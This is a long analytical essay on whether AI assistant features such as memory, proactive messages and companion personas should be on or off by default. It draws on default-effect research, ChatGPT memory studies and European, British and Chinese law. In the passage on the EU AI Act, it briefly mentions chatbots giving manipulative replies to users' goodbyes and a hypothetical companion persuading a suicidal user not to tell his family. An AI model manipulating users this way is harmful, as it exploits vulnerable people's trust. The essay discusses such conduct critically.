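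Expiring consent would turn a feature off after, say, three months unless the user agreed again. The banks' experience with overdrafts is a good reason to try it. *Data Point* (Bakker, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) found that customers very rarely changed their overdraft choice, even though those who had opted in paid an average of $21.61 a month in overdraft and rejected-payment fees, compared with $2.98 for the rest. Since many customers didn't know they had opted in, some would probably have let their consent lapse.

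Having opt-ins expire every three months would suit people with little technical knowledge and people who turned a feature on during a crisis that has since passed. Devoted companion users would simply renew. Each renewal would also give the company a chance to promote the feature, so it should take one neutral question, and the feature should turn off if the user doesn't answer.

Parental controls let a parent decide instead of the child. They work best if the locked setting is protective by default, because a permissive default protects only children whose parents find the controls and use them. Mrkva's results suggest that the parents who know least about the technology would be the most likely to leave either default in place. Parental controls don't protect teenagers who have registered as adults, or isolated adults.

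The last addition is a limit that starts when the assistant detects signs of distress. It might stop follow-up messages or make the persona less intimate. Unlike the other three additions, it can protect an adult who has opted in and wants to carry on. Suppose that in the invented example it catches 70% of vulnerable users and wrongly restricts 5% of the others. The table adds this limit to the earlier results.

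| Setting in the invented example | Vulnerable users with the full persona | Other users with it | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Off by default | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Off by default, with a week's wait | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| On by default, with distress limits | 27 | about 770 | 3% |
| Off by default, with distress limits | 18 | 171 | 10% |

On these numbers, leaving the persona on by default and limiting it when a user shows signs of distress protects more vulnerable users than opt-in does, and lets far more of the other users keep it. The detector would only have to catch more than one in three vulnerable users to protect more of them than opt-in alone.

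This may overstate the case for distress limits, since nobody has shown that an assistant can reach 70%. Loneliness may leave fewer signs in a chat than suicidal thoughts do. A detector that needs several conversations to notice a problem also needs some form of memory, so making memory opt-in could weaken it. Users might hide their distress to keep the persona, and someone attached to a companion could feel rejected if it suddenly became less warm. The company would also have to use what it detected against its own short-term interest, whereas banks that could identify their most vulnerable customers sold to them more aggressively.

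For now, limits triggered by signs of distress look more useful as an addition to opt-in than as a replacement for it. The case for them is strongest in acute crises, when the signs are clearest and the user loses little from a temporary limit.

### The missing figures for assistants

There is little direct evidence from AI assistants. No AI company seems to have published opt-in rates for users at different levels of risk, so it is unclear whether the 60% and 20% in the invented example are close to the real rates for any feature. The overdraft figures can't replace this data, because a lonely person may value a companion, while few people want to pay a bank fee.

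The CFPB's method would work well for AI assistants. The CFPB sorted customers by risk before the rule took effect, so opting in couldn't have changed which group they were in. An AI company could ask volunteers about their loneliness, recent crises and technical knowledge before offering them a feature, and record how much they already used the assistant. A randomised trial comparing opt-in with opt-out, with results reported separately for each group, would then show whom the default protects. Minors would need a separate study with their parents' consent, because a study of adults can't test a parental lock.

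If nearly all isolated heavy users had the feature on under both defaults, the argument would move to the design of the feature.

The company should also withhold prompts about the feature from half of the opt-in group. If vulnerable users opt in more often only when the company prompts them, a rule against repeated prompts might be enough. If they also opt in more often without prompts, they are looking for the feature themselves. About 300 people in each risk group, under each version of the opt-in, would usually be enough to detect a difference between opt-in rates of 30% and 20%.

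OpenAI already has figures on which American Pro users opted in to texts from their dots. It could begin by comparing opt-in rates among the heaviest and lightest users, based on their ChatGPT use in the month before. Heavy users aren't necessarily isolated, and many Pro subscribers use ChatGPT for work, but a large gap would be a reason to find out more about the users who opted in.

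## What the research predicts for each feature

No AI company seems to have published the share of users who turn memory off, silence proactive messages or change an assistant's manner. Any forecast therefore has to draw on research into pensions, overdrafts, cookie banners and phone apps, plus a few small studies of chatbot users. That research suggests people are more likely to change a default if they can see it, if its drawbacks appear early, if they have strong preferences, if switching is easy and if the company gains when they switch.

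The table applies these points to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The answers are judgements, not measurements.

| Question | Memory | Proactive messages | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is the setting? | Hardly, since its effects blend into the answers | Very, since each message interrupts | The manner shows in every reply, but few people think of it as a setting |
| How soon do costs appear? | Often months later | With the first unwanted message | Late, once an attachment has formed |
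| How strong are preferences? | Weak for most people | Moderate, and different for each kind of message | Weak for most people, very strong for some |
| What does switching take? | Finding a menu, and more work to delete what the assistant has stored | A few taps, in the app or on the phone | A menu, or one sentence in a chat |
| What does the company gain when it is on? | More useful answers, and users with more to lose by leaving | More visits | Longer chats, and sometimes attachment |

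### Memory should stay as shipped

The research predicts that most people will keep whichever memory setting they start with. This prediction is more certain if memory is on by default. OpenAI calls memory "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience", so it has no reason to persuade users to turn it off. If memory were off by default, the company would have good reason to prompt people to turn it on, and more of them might leave the default, as happened with the overdraft rule.

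Some people have strong views about memory. When OpenAI extended it to past chats, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said he wouldn't turn it on because he didn't want personal details to change the answers he gets at work, VentureBeat reported. But most users probably never compare answers with and without memory. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared answers to a request for companies a person might like. Models with no information about the user named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% when real users asked from their own accounts. Memory may not explain the whole difference, but a user sees only her own answer, so she can't tell what it would have been without her history.

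A stored instruction can cause problems that stay hidden for a long time. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. He forgot the instruction, even though he had written it himself, and for months the tool left out useful preprints without producing an error.

### Do users know that memory is on?

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports the most direct test, a small one in which ten computer science students did office tasks on a copy of ChatGPT without being told that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the memory switch was under the profile icon, as it was in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for it. In the second session, a panel with a shortcut to the switch appeared whenever a student tried to send sensitive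 information. Eight students noticed the privacy settings, and two of them turned memory off.

Making the switch visible had some effect, but most students still kept memory on. They said it saved them from repeating prompts and improved the answers. Four students opted out of training, which gave them nothing in return. The study probably overstates how much people want memory, because turning it off in the study's copy of the chatbot also made the chatbot forget the previous message in the same conversation. One of the two students who turned memory off wondered whether that would happen, and the other didn't seem to expect it.

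Some people don't know that an assistant's memory lasts between conversations. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Two thought memory ended with the conversation, and one wasn't sure it existed. Users who believe that closing a chat erases the assistant's memory of it have no reason to look for a memory setting.

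Larger surveys have asked about training on users' chats, a separate setting that is also on by default. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots every week. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% weren't sure. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 53% of Americans didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies train on chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and its 1,944 respondents came from an online panel and included people who don't use AI. Still, the 2024 British survey found almost the same share (53.8%).

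In their survey of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users, Wang and colleagues included questions about whether people knew of the memory feature, would use it and wanted instructions for turning it off. The paper doesn't report the answers, but the researchers have released their data, so the answers could be counted quickly if they are included.

### What donated memories contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, to study who initiated each of 2,050 saved memories. The researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" and "save". They found a request in only 4% of cases, and ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own.

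Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, did the same for 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowing for misspellings and other languages. They also found that ChatGPT had initiated more than 95% of entries. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used an AI model to judge 12,112 memories and estimated that users had requested 0.6% of them. The two studies probably share some donors, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

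Columbia Journalism Review contrasts the 96% figure with OpenAI's memory documentation, which says "You're in control" five times. But the figure measures who started an entry, not whether the user minded. OpenAI has always said that ChatGPT may save details without being asked, and about 65% of Garimella's memories were mundane, such as a preference for short answers.

More worryingly, Dash and colleagues found that 28% of memory entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of users, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless asked. These figures are rough, because an AI model assigned the labels and matched human annotators only 74% of the time.

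Zaman and Hoque found that saved memories could turn a passing symptom into what looked like a lasting diagnosis. Garimella found that more than one in four users had saved memories that identified someone else, such as a child or a former partner. Either problem may not show up until a later chat, if at all.

All three studies cover the older system of saved notes, in which ChatGPT tells users when it saves something. The system that replaced it in June 2026 works in the background, so users may now notice even less.

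### A forecast for memory

Suppose a company gives new adult users an assistant with the memory switch in a menu and never prompts them about it. Let *a* be the share who consider the setting within six months, and *w* the share who want memory once they have considered it. If people who consider the setting get what they want, and everyone else keeps the default, then the share with memory on is

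- under opt-in: a × w
- under active choice: w
- under opt-out: 1 − a × (1 − w).

Subtracting the first line from the third gives 1 − a, so in this model the strength of the default equals the share of people who never consider the setting, regardless of how popular memory is.

The forecast assumes that *a*, the share of users who consider the choice, is 25%, with a range from 10% to 64%. The central guess is higher than the 14.1% who knew about the training opt-out, because memory gets more publicity and its effects sometimes show in the answers. The top of the range comes from the pension plan Madrian and Shea studied, where the 36-point gap between opt-out and opt-in implies that 64% of employees considered the choice. This is the upper limit because people surely give less attention to memory than to a pension.

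The assumed value of *w*, the share of people who want memory, is 60%, with a range from 45% to 75%. About 44% of people accept Apple's tracking prompt, 61% of choices on a cookie banner with equal buttons were to accept everything, and six of the eight students who noticed the memory switch left it on. None of these is a good measure of how many people want memory, but together they make a very low or very high figure less likely.

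| Starting setting | Lowest | Central forecast | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, no prompts | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| Active choice | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Opt-out | 65% | 90% | 98% |

(The outer columns use whichever values of *a* and *w* give the most extreme result for that row.)

The central forecast implies a much stronger default effect (d = 1.70) than the average of 0.68 in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. An average effect would raise the share of users with memory on from 15% under opt-in to 45% under opt-out, whereas the forecast is 90%. The forecast is higher because people in many of those studies had the question in front of them, while most users of an assistant may never see the memory switch, and it will be wrong if this difference doesn't hold.

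The donated histories provide a partial check. In Dash's sample, 65 of the 80 users had at least one saved memory, as did 766 of Garimella's roughly 1,200 donors. These people left memory on long enough for ChatGPT to save something, so there was no rush to turn it off on the first day, though they may have turned it off later.

Of the 80 users, 25 (31%) had asked ChatGPT at least once to save or change a memory, which is a better guide to how many people would opt in. This is twice the central forecast but still within the range. Dash and colleagues only included people with at least 100 conversations, and typing "remember this" is easier than finding a menu, so 31% is probably too high for ordinary users. But some people who valued memory may not have asked because ChatGPT was already saving memories automatically.

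If the company prompted everybody, the opt-in row would no longer apply, and use would rise to the active-choice figures, or above them if the prompt was manipulative. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that when a cookie banner's design encourages people to opt in, the practical effect is almost the same as opt-out.

The prediction is wrong if, without prompts, the gap between opt-out and opt-in after six months is smaller than the pension plan's 36 points. A company could also test the explanation by telling a random half of its users that memory is on and giving them a link to the setting. If those users were no more likely to turn it off than the other half, low visibility would not be why people keep it on.

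### Proactive messages should lose more users

People will probably silence unprompted messages more often than they turn memory off, because an unwanted message annoys them immediately. They can also block an app's notifications on their phone, whatever the app's own setting, and they often see a permission prompt before the first one arrives.

The research supports only a cautious prediction about proactive messages. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), people went 24 hours without push notifications, and afterwards more than half reduced the number they received. The day without notifications seems to have shown them what they were and weren't missing. But the same paper cites research showing that phone users rarely change these settings, and an earlier study in which everyone who had turned off email notifications turned them back on. Annoyance alone often isn't enough to make people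 change their settings.

People's answers to permission prompts don't always reflect their wishes. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, describes a participant who dislikes notifications but allows them every time.

People also distinguish between kinds of message. Some participants in the 24-hour study silenced every app except their messengers. Users will therefore probably keep price alerts they asked for turned on longer than a companion's attempts to restart a chat. Reactions to texts from OpenAI's dots are harder to predict, because the texts arrive in the app where people read messages from friends. Blocking that app's notifications would also block the ones from friends, so the user has to mute the conversation with the dot instead.

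Companies have a strong incentive to get users to turn on notifications. *Knock-Knock* (2018) quotes an industry figure that in 2015, people with push notifications on opened an app 14.7 times a month, compared with 5.4 for people with them off. Keen users are more likely to allow notifications, so the notifications may explain little of this difference. But a company that credits notifications with all of it will keep asking users to turn them on, and an opt-in default for proactive messages may not keep those messages off for long.

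The prediction should be tested on users who start with both memory and proactive messages on. It is wrong if, after six months, no more of them have silenced the messages than have turned memory off. The count of people who silenced messages has to include those who used their phone's controls, because the company's setting will still be on for them.

### Personas should divide people

People who don't much care how an assistant talks will probably keep a neutral default, and people who want a companion will probably change it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with some people who wanted a companion. One had been attached to the same original character for six or seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed, and had used it for role-play on Character.AI, ChatGPT, Kimi and Xingye. Another wrote long romances with invented characters in conversations of up to about 1,000 turns.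 Someone who recreates a character every time they change apps won't be deterred by having to change a setting.

The researchers interviewed people who already used companions, so the study can't show how common such users are. Most people who open a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet probably have no persona in mind and will get the company's default style. The warmth of that style, which affected attachment in the British trial, matters more for them than whether a companion mode starts on or off.

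To test the prediction, a company could ask new users how much they want a companion before they see the product, then randomly assign them a neutral or companion-like starting style. In an invented example, 70% of people who want a companion end up with one under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, while the figures for everyone else are 5% and 75%. Switching from opt-in to opt-out therefore raises the share with a companion by 20 percentage points in the first group and 70 in the second. The prediction would be wrong if the default had at least as large an effect on people who wanted a companion as on the others.

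### Where assistants differ from pension plans

These predictions treat each setting separately, but a user may keep memory on for the sake of the persona. One of Zhang's interviewees said that an assistant with memory would be "like someone who knows you" and bring "a sense of closeness". If she turned memory off, she would lose the companion as well as the convenience. The forecast above is for an assistant without a companion persona, and users of a companion app should be less likely to turn memory off.

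Users may also suspect that a setting affects unrelated features. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports that some people wondered whether opting out of data sharing had made them lose voice chat or prevented them from logging in to ChatGPT's iPhone app. A worry like that could keep people from changing a default they dislike, even if it has no basis.

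Unlike employees joining a pension plan, users can also change an assistant by talking to it, for example by saying "remember that I'm vegetarian" or "talk to me like an old friend". Asking is easier than finding a menu, so the forecast of how many people will opt in may be too low. When a user says "remember this" while memory is off, the company has a natural opportunity to offer it.

Asking the assistant in conversation works less well for turning features off. OpenAI explains that the original chat remains if a user tells ChatGPT not to bring up a subject. One of Hadi Nezhad's students asked the chatbot to replace the names in some emails to protect people's identities, but he had already sent it the names.

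The largest difference is that a default can change what people want, but the forecast assumes that *w* is the same whatever setting they start with. After a year with memory on, the assistant knows more about the user, so she has more to lose by turning it off, whereas someone who stops paying into a pension keeps what she has saved. A companion's user may have grown attached to it before she thinks to reconsider.

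A company could check for this by asking people in the opt-in and opt-out groups, after six months, the same neutral question about whether they want memory. If more people in the opt-out group say yes, they might have learned what memory is good for, or they might not want to lose what the assistant has stored. To help separate these explanations, the company could also ask whether they would turn memory on in a new, empty account. People who had learned its value should say yes, while those who wanted it only in the old account would be trying to keep their history.

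## Defaults under European, British and Chinese rules

A company might sell the same assistant in Milan, Manchester and Shanghai with memory on by default. If a customer never opens the settings, whether the company has broken the law depends on where the customer lives, how old they are and what they have typed.

The table shows the legal position as of December 2026. Guidance shows companies how a regulator interprets the binding rules, and proposals have no legal effect yet.

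| Rule | Status | Can memory start on? | Does the rule rely on consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | Binding | Possibly for adults, but hardly for sensitive data such as health | Consent is one of six legal grounds |
| Digital Services Act (EU law on online services) | Binding | Yes, and its design rules probably don't reach most standalone assistants | No |
| EU guidelines on minors | Guidance | Chatbots built into platforms should start off for minors | Partly, since the minor can turn the chatbot on |
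| AI Act's ban on manipulation (EU) | Binding | Yes, unless the system manipulates people in a way likely to cause significant harm | No |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Proposal | Not for minors, except for safety | Unclear |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Proposal | Yes for adults, perhaps with a compulsory off switch | No, adults would opt out |
| Digital Omnibus (EU) | Proposal | Yes, more easily than now | Less than the GDPR does now |
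| Children's Code (UK) | Statutory guidance | Not for under-18s without a compelling reason | Partly, since the child can change the setting |
| Personal Information Protection Law (China) | Binding | Only if the service needs it | Usually |
| Measures on human-like AI (China) | Binding since 15 July 2026 | Unclear, since they mainly concern how companions behave | Mostly no |

### A box that was already ticked

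The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any company that handles information about identifiable people in the EU. The company needs a legal ground for everything it does with that information. Consent is one ground, but it requires a clear positive act, so leaving a setting at its default doesn't count as consent.

The leading judgment is *Planet49* (2019), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. It concerned a promotional lottery on a German website. The entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place advertising cookies on the entrant's computer. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent. The company couldn't tell whether an entrant had agreed, because she might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box.

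A memory setting that is on by default is equivalent to a pre-ticked box, only less visible. If consent is the company's only legal basis for using memory, the setting must stay off until the user turns it on, or the company must ask the user to choose.

Consent is the only legal ground for advertising cookies because the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law from the GDPR, requires it before anyone stores information on a person's device, unless the service strictly needs that information. But an assistant's memories are usually stored on the company's own servers, where the directive mostly doesn't apply and the GDPR offers grounds other than consent.

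### Remembering without asking

Two of the GDPR's other grounds might cover memory. One allows a company to use data as necessary to fulfil its contract with the user. The other, "legitimate interests", allows it to use data it needs for a lawful aim, unless the user's interests outweigh that aim. Children's interests get extra weight. The user can object later, so this ground works like an opt-out.

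The contract ground looks weak. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU doubted that a social network needs personalised content to provide its service, because the network could offer an equivalent version without personalisation. Similarly, an assistant that lets users turn memory off can work without memory.

Legitimate interests are a more promising legal basis. The company can argue that memory saves people from repeating themselves, which is why most of Hadi Nezhad's students kept it on. But the balancing test also depends on what people reasonably expect. Two of Zhang's interviewees thought an assistant forgets each conversation, and it is hard to argue that such users expected a lasting record. A company therefore improves its legal position by announcing plainly that memory is on, and Lemken's review suggests it would lose few users by doing so.

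Using sensitive information is harder to justify. The GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among other things, and a company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use it. It also needs an exception, usually the user's explicit consent. Dash and colleagues found such data in saved memories, so an assistant that remembers everything by default will sooner or later store information that usually requires explicit consent.

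When OpenAI gave free users a lighter version of past-chat memory in June 2025, it asked those in Britain and the European Economic Area to opt in. Elsewhere, free users who already had memory enabled got the upgrade automatically.

### What "necessary" means for a memory

Even when a company has a legal ground for processing personal data, Article 25(2), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, requires it to ensure that "by default" it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. *Recommendations on shaping technology according to GDPR provisions* (2018) interprets the article as requiring the minimum amount of data and the shortest storage period. It also acknowledges that software makers had not usually worked this way.

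PANELFIT's *Analysis of Data Protection by Default in Art. 25(2) GDPR* gives an example that closely resembles an assistant's memory. An online shop needs a customer's address and payment details to send an order. It may also offer a box the customer can tick to have the shop save those details for next time. The shop handles the same data either way, but keeps it longer if the customer ticks the box.

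Whether memory can be on by default depends largely on how the company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to answer today's question about dinner, last month's chats are rarely necessary, and memory should be off by default. Memory is necessary by definition if the purpose is to provide an assistant that knows its user, but that description seems too convenient, because a company could justify almost any default by writing the feature into the purpose. Memory corresponds to the optional box in the shop example.

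Under Article 25(2), people who want memory off by default therefore have the better argument. But no European court or data protection authority seems to have applied it to an assistant's memory, and a company would reply that its users signed up for a personal assistant.

### The Replika decisions

Europe's best-known enforcement action against a companion app didn't settle the question either. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country. Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025) reports that the Garante cited specific risks to children.

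In its second decision, on 10 April 2025, the Garante fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million and ordered it to comply with the law, according to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of European data protection authorities. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports that the Garante found Luka hadn't identified a legal ground for using people's data until the day of the 2023 order. The app had no age checks, although Luka said that minors couldn't use it, and the checks added later still had gaps. Its privacy policy was also defective.

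The Garante found a breach of Article 25(1), the general duty to build data protection into a product, but did not list a breach of Article 25(2), on defaults. So the case shows that a company has to choose its legal ground before it starts processing personal data, and that excluding children on paper isn't enough. It would have been a different and harder case if the company had named legitimate interests as its ground and checked ages properly.

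### Why most assistants slip past the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. This seems to ban the manipulative memory prompt described earlier.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover a prompt asking to use personal data. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's unfair-practices directive already covers. The GDPR covers such prompts.

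Under the DSA, an online platform stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public at their request. A private chat with an assistant doesn't do that. Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to talk to, is more likely to qualify, and a chatbot inside Instagram is part of a platform. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes standalone chatbots as in a grey area under both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act.

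The campaign group CCDH (2026), which works against online harm, wants the European Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines. It also wants the EU to add a category for chatbots when it reviews the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2027. Designation would oblige a company to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. It wouldn't make the company subject to the DSA's rule on interface design, Article 25, which covers platforms but not search engines. A new category would do more about interface design if legislators extended Article 25 to it.

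In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28, which requires platforms open to minors to keep them safe. Under the guidelines, minors' accounts should be private by default, with autoplay and push notifications off, and notifications should stay off during sleeping hours. A platform's AI chatbot shouldn't start automatically, and the platform shouldn't encourage minors to use it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28. They come close to the off-by-default view, since minors can still turn the chatbot on.

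The Commission's case against TikTok goes further because it also concerns adults. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations broke the DSA. It relied on the duty of the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, which applies regardless of what users agreed to. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and TikTok's own test of its time limit supports that view.

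The Commission's view is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it before any decision. In November 2026 Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* still described both TikTok and Meta as under investigation. If the Commission confirms its view, the largest platforms will find it harder to defend a feature on the grounds that users can turn it off. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant only if the DSA's risk duties also applied to it.

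### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers chatbots wherever they run. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm threshold. A user's consent doesn't make a banned system lawful.

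Turning memory on by default is not in itself a manipulative technique, so Article 5 has little to do with the customer in Milan. It is more relevant to personas. De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, but keeping someone in a chat for another minute or so is hardly significant harm. Article 5 would apply much more clearly to a companion that persuaded a suicidal user not to tell his family.

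*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the ban is of limited use against companions because manipulation is hard to define and the harm threshold often excludes psychological harm, though the Act's preamble expressly mentions psychological health. The practical difficulty is proving harm, because dependence builds up over months of conversations and the best trials of companion-like chatbots have found attachment without measurable damage to health. Loneliness is also not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities.

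Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, conclude that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, though several of its laws may apply. Two European Commission proposals would partly fill this gap.

### The KIDS Act and memory

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Of these European texts, its Article 14 comes closest to a rule about an assistant's memory. By default, companions and general chatbots that minors can use could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

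The Commission's reason is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Roeingh calls the result a memory paradox, because memory can deepen a child's attachment but can also reveal danger. The same conflict arose over New York's bill. The safety exception would give OpenAI some of what it wants for teenagers.

The exception could be broad, however, because the assistant has to keep all chats, including the harmless ones, to recognise a pattern across them. The difference would then be in how the system uses old conversations. It could consult them to detect a crisis but not to ask how the football match went. Outsiders would struggle to check that a company had kept these uses separate.

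The rule's effect also depends on who could change the default. If a 15-year-old could switch memory on herself, the rule would be an ordinary opt-in, and her assistant could prompt her to do so every week. If the change required a parent, she would be unable to turn memory on herself.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, put the aim more bluntly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh doubts that the line is so clear, because a consistently warm and agreeable chatbot can feel like a friend without claiming to be one. The British steering experiment supports his doubt, since attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately friendly.

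### An off switch for adults

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

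According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), services would have to let adults disable features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Those features could still be on by default. Punto Informatico's account of a leaked draft gives infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications as examples, so an assistant's proactive messages might well qualify. Memory is a doubtful case, because the two trials that tested it found little sign that it draws people in.

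Respondents to the Commission's own consultation had favoured stronger measures. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 78% wanted addictive features off by default for minors, and 58% wanted them off for everyone. However, people who answer consultations aren't a random sample.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves users to do the work. The Netflix study supports her objection, since many viewers who disliked autoplay had never turned it off.

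Patrick Grady, ITIF's head of European technology policy, criticises the proposal from the opposite direction (ITIF, 2026). He calls addictive design a "made-up category", because social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause it. He also asks whether a gripping book would count. He is right that there is no recognised diagnosis, but a legislator doesn't need one to regulate a feature that makes people use a product more than they wanted to. The Phone Dashboard experiment measured roughly this kind of overuse. The proposal would be easier to defend if its definition relied on a test for such overuse instead of on the word "compulsive".

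The proposal is tougher on dark patterns. Its ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including assistants, and so would close the gap in the DSA. The leaked draft listed ten patterns that would always be illegal, including constant pressure to change a choice already made and presenting a refusal as a mistake. A company could then no longer ask about memory every week, or label the refusal "No, I'll keep repeating myself". The list also includes notifications that falsely suggest somebody has contacted the user, which is relevant to companion apps.

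Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out two less obvious provisions of the act. One confirms that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", so manipulating a user into staying in a chat could be an unfair practice even if she pays nothing. They describe this as a clarification of existing law, so a regulator might try the argument now. The other forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's new digital rules. If it worked, it would partly address Willis's worry that companies will push people out of protective defaults.

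### The Digital Omnibus and fewer requests for consent

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would change when companies have to ask for consent. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies in one click, wait at least six months before asking again, and eventually obey a signal from the browser. The signal resembles the shared setting that Farronato and colleagues favour. These rules cover information on people's devices, so they wouldn't stop an assistant from repeating a question about memory.

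Another part of the proposal would help companies that want memory on by default. It would confirm that they may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests outweigh the company's. Companies can already argue this, but they could do so with more confidence if the proposal became law.

None of this seems to have become law. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still listed the Digital Omnibus among the Commission's proposals on 23 November 2026. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation". The similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI is separate and already final, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*.

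### The Children's Code in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and the British text, *Data protection by design and by default*, has the same rule on defaults. Adult customers in Britain are therefore in much the same position as those in the EU.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has a more specific code for under-18s, called the Children's Code. It has been in force since September 2020, though companies had a year to adapt. It covers online services that children are likely to use, even if the company didn't intend them for children, so it can apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. The code isn't itself law, but the regulator has to take it into account, and so do courts where it is relevant.

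Under the code's standard on default settings, children's settings must be "high privacy" unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, considering the child's best interests. The standard on nudging forbids companies to lead children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy protections. Companies therefore may not talk children out of the protective default, a restriction that the Federal Reserve's overdraft rule lacked.

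Under the code, companies should also give children a choice about data used to "personalise" a service beyond its core. Memory uses data this way, so it should be off by default for children. A company might argue that detecting a crisis is a compelling reason to turn it on. That argument has some force for a memory limited to safety information, but little for one that also stores favourite bands. When a child changes a setting, the code suggests offering to apply the change to the current session only, which would suit a homework project that needs memory for an afternoon.

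The government's newer plans concern content more than settings. According to the law firm CMS, chatbots would have to use effective age checks to keep children away from features designed for sexually explicit interaction, but teenagers could still use mainstream assistants. Critics say the plans miss general companion apps, where users can create an intimate character themselves. Ministers had not yet announced wider measures on chatbots.

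### China's rules on human-like AI

On paper, the customer in Shanghai has a stronger claim than the other two. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets companies use personal data with consent, where a contract requires it, and in a few other situations. It has no general ground of legitimate interests. If the assistant can work without memory, the company needs her consent to use it, and silence doesn't count as consent. Sensitive data needs separate consent. All data about children under 14 counts as sensitive, and a parent has to agree to its use.

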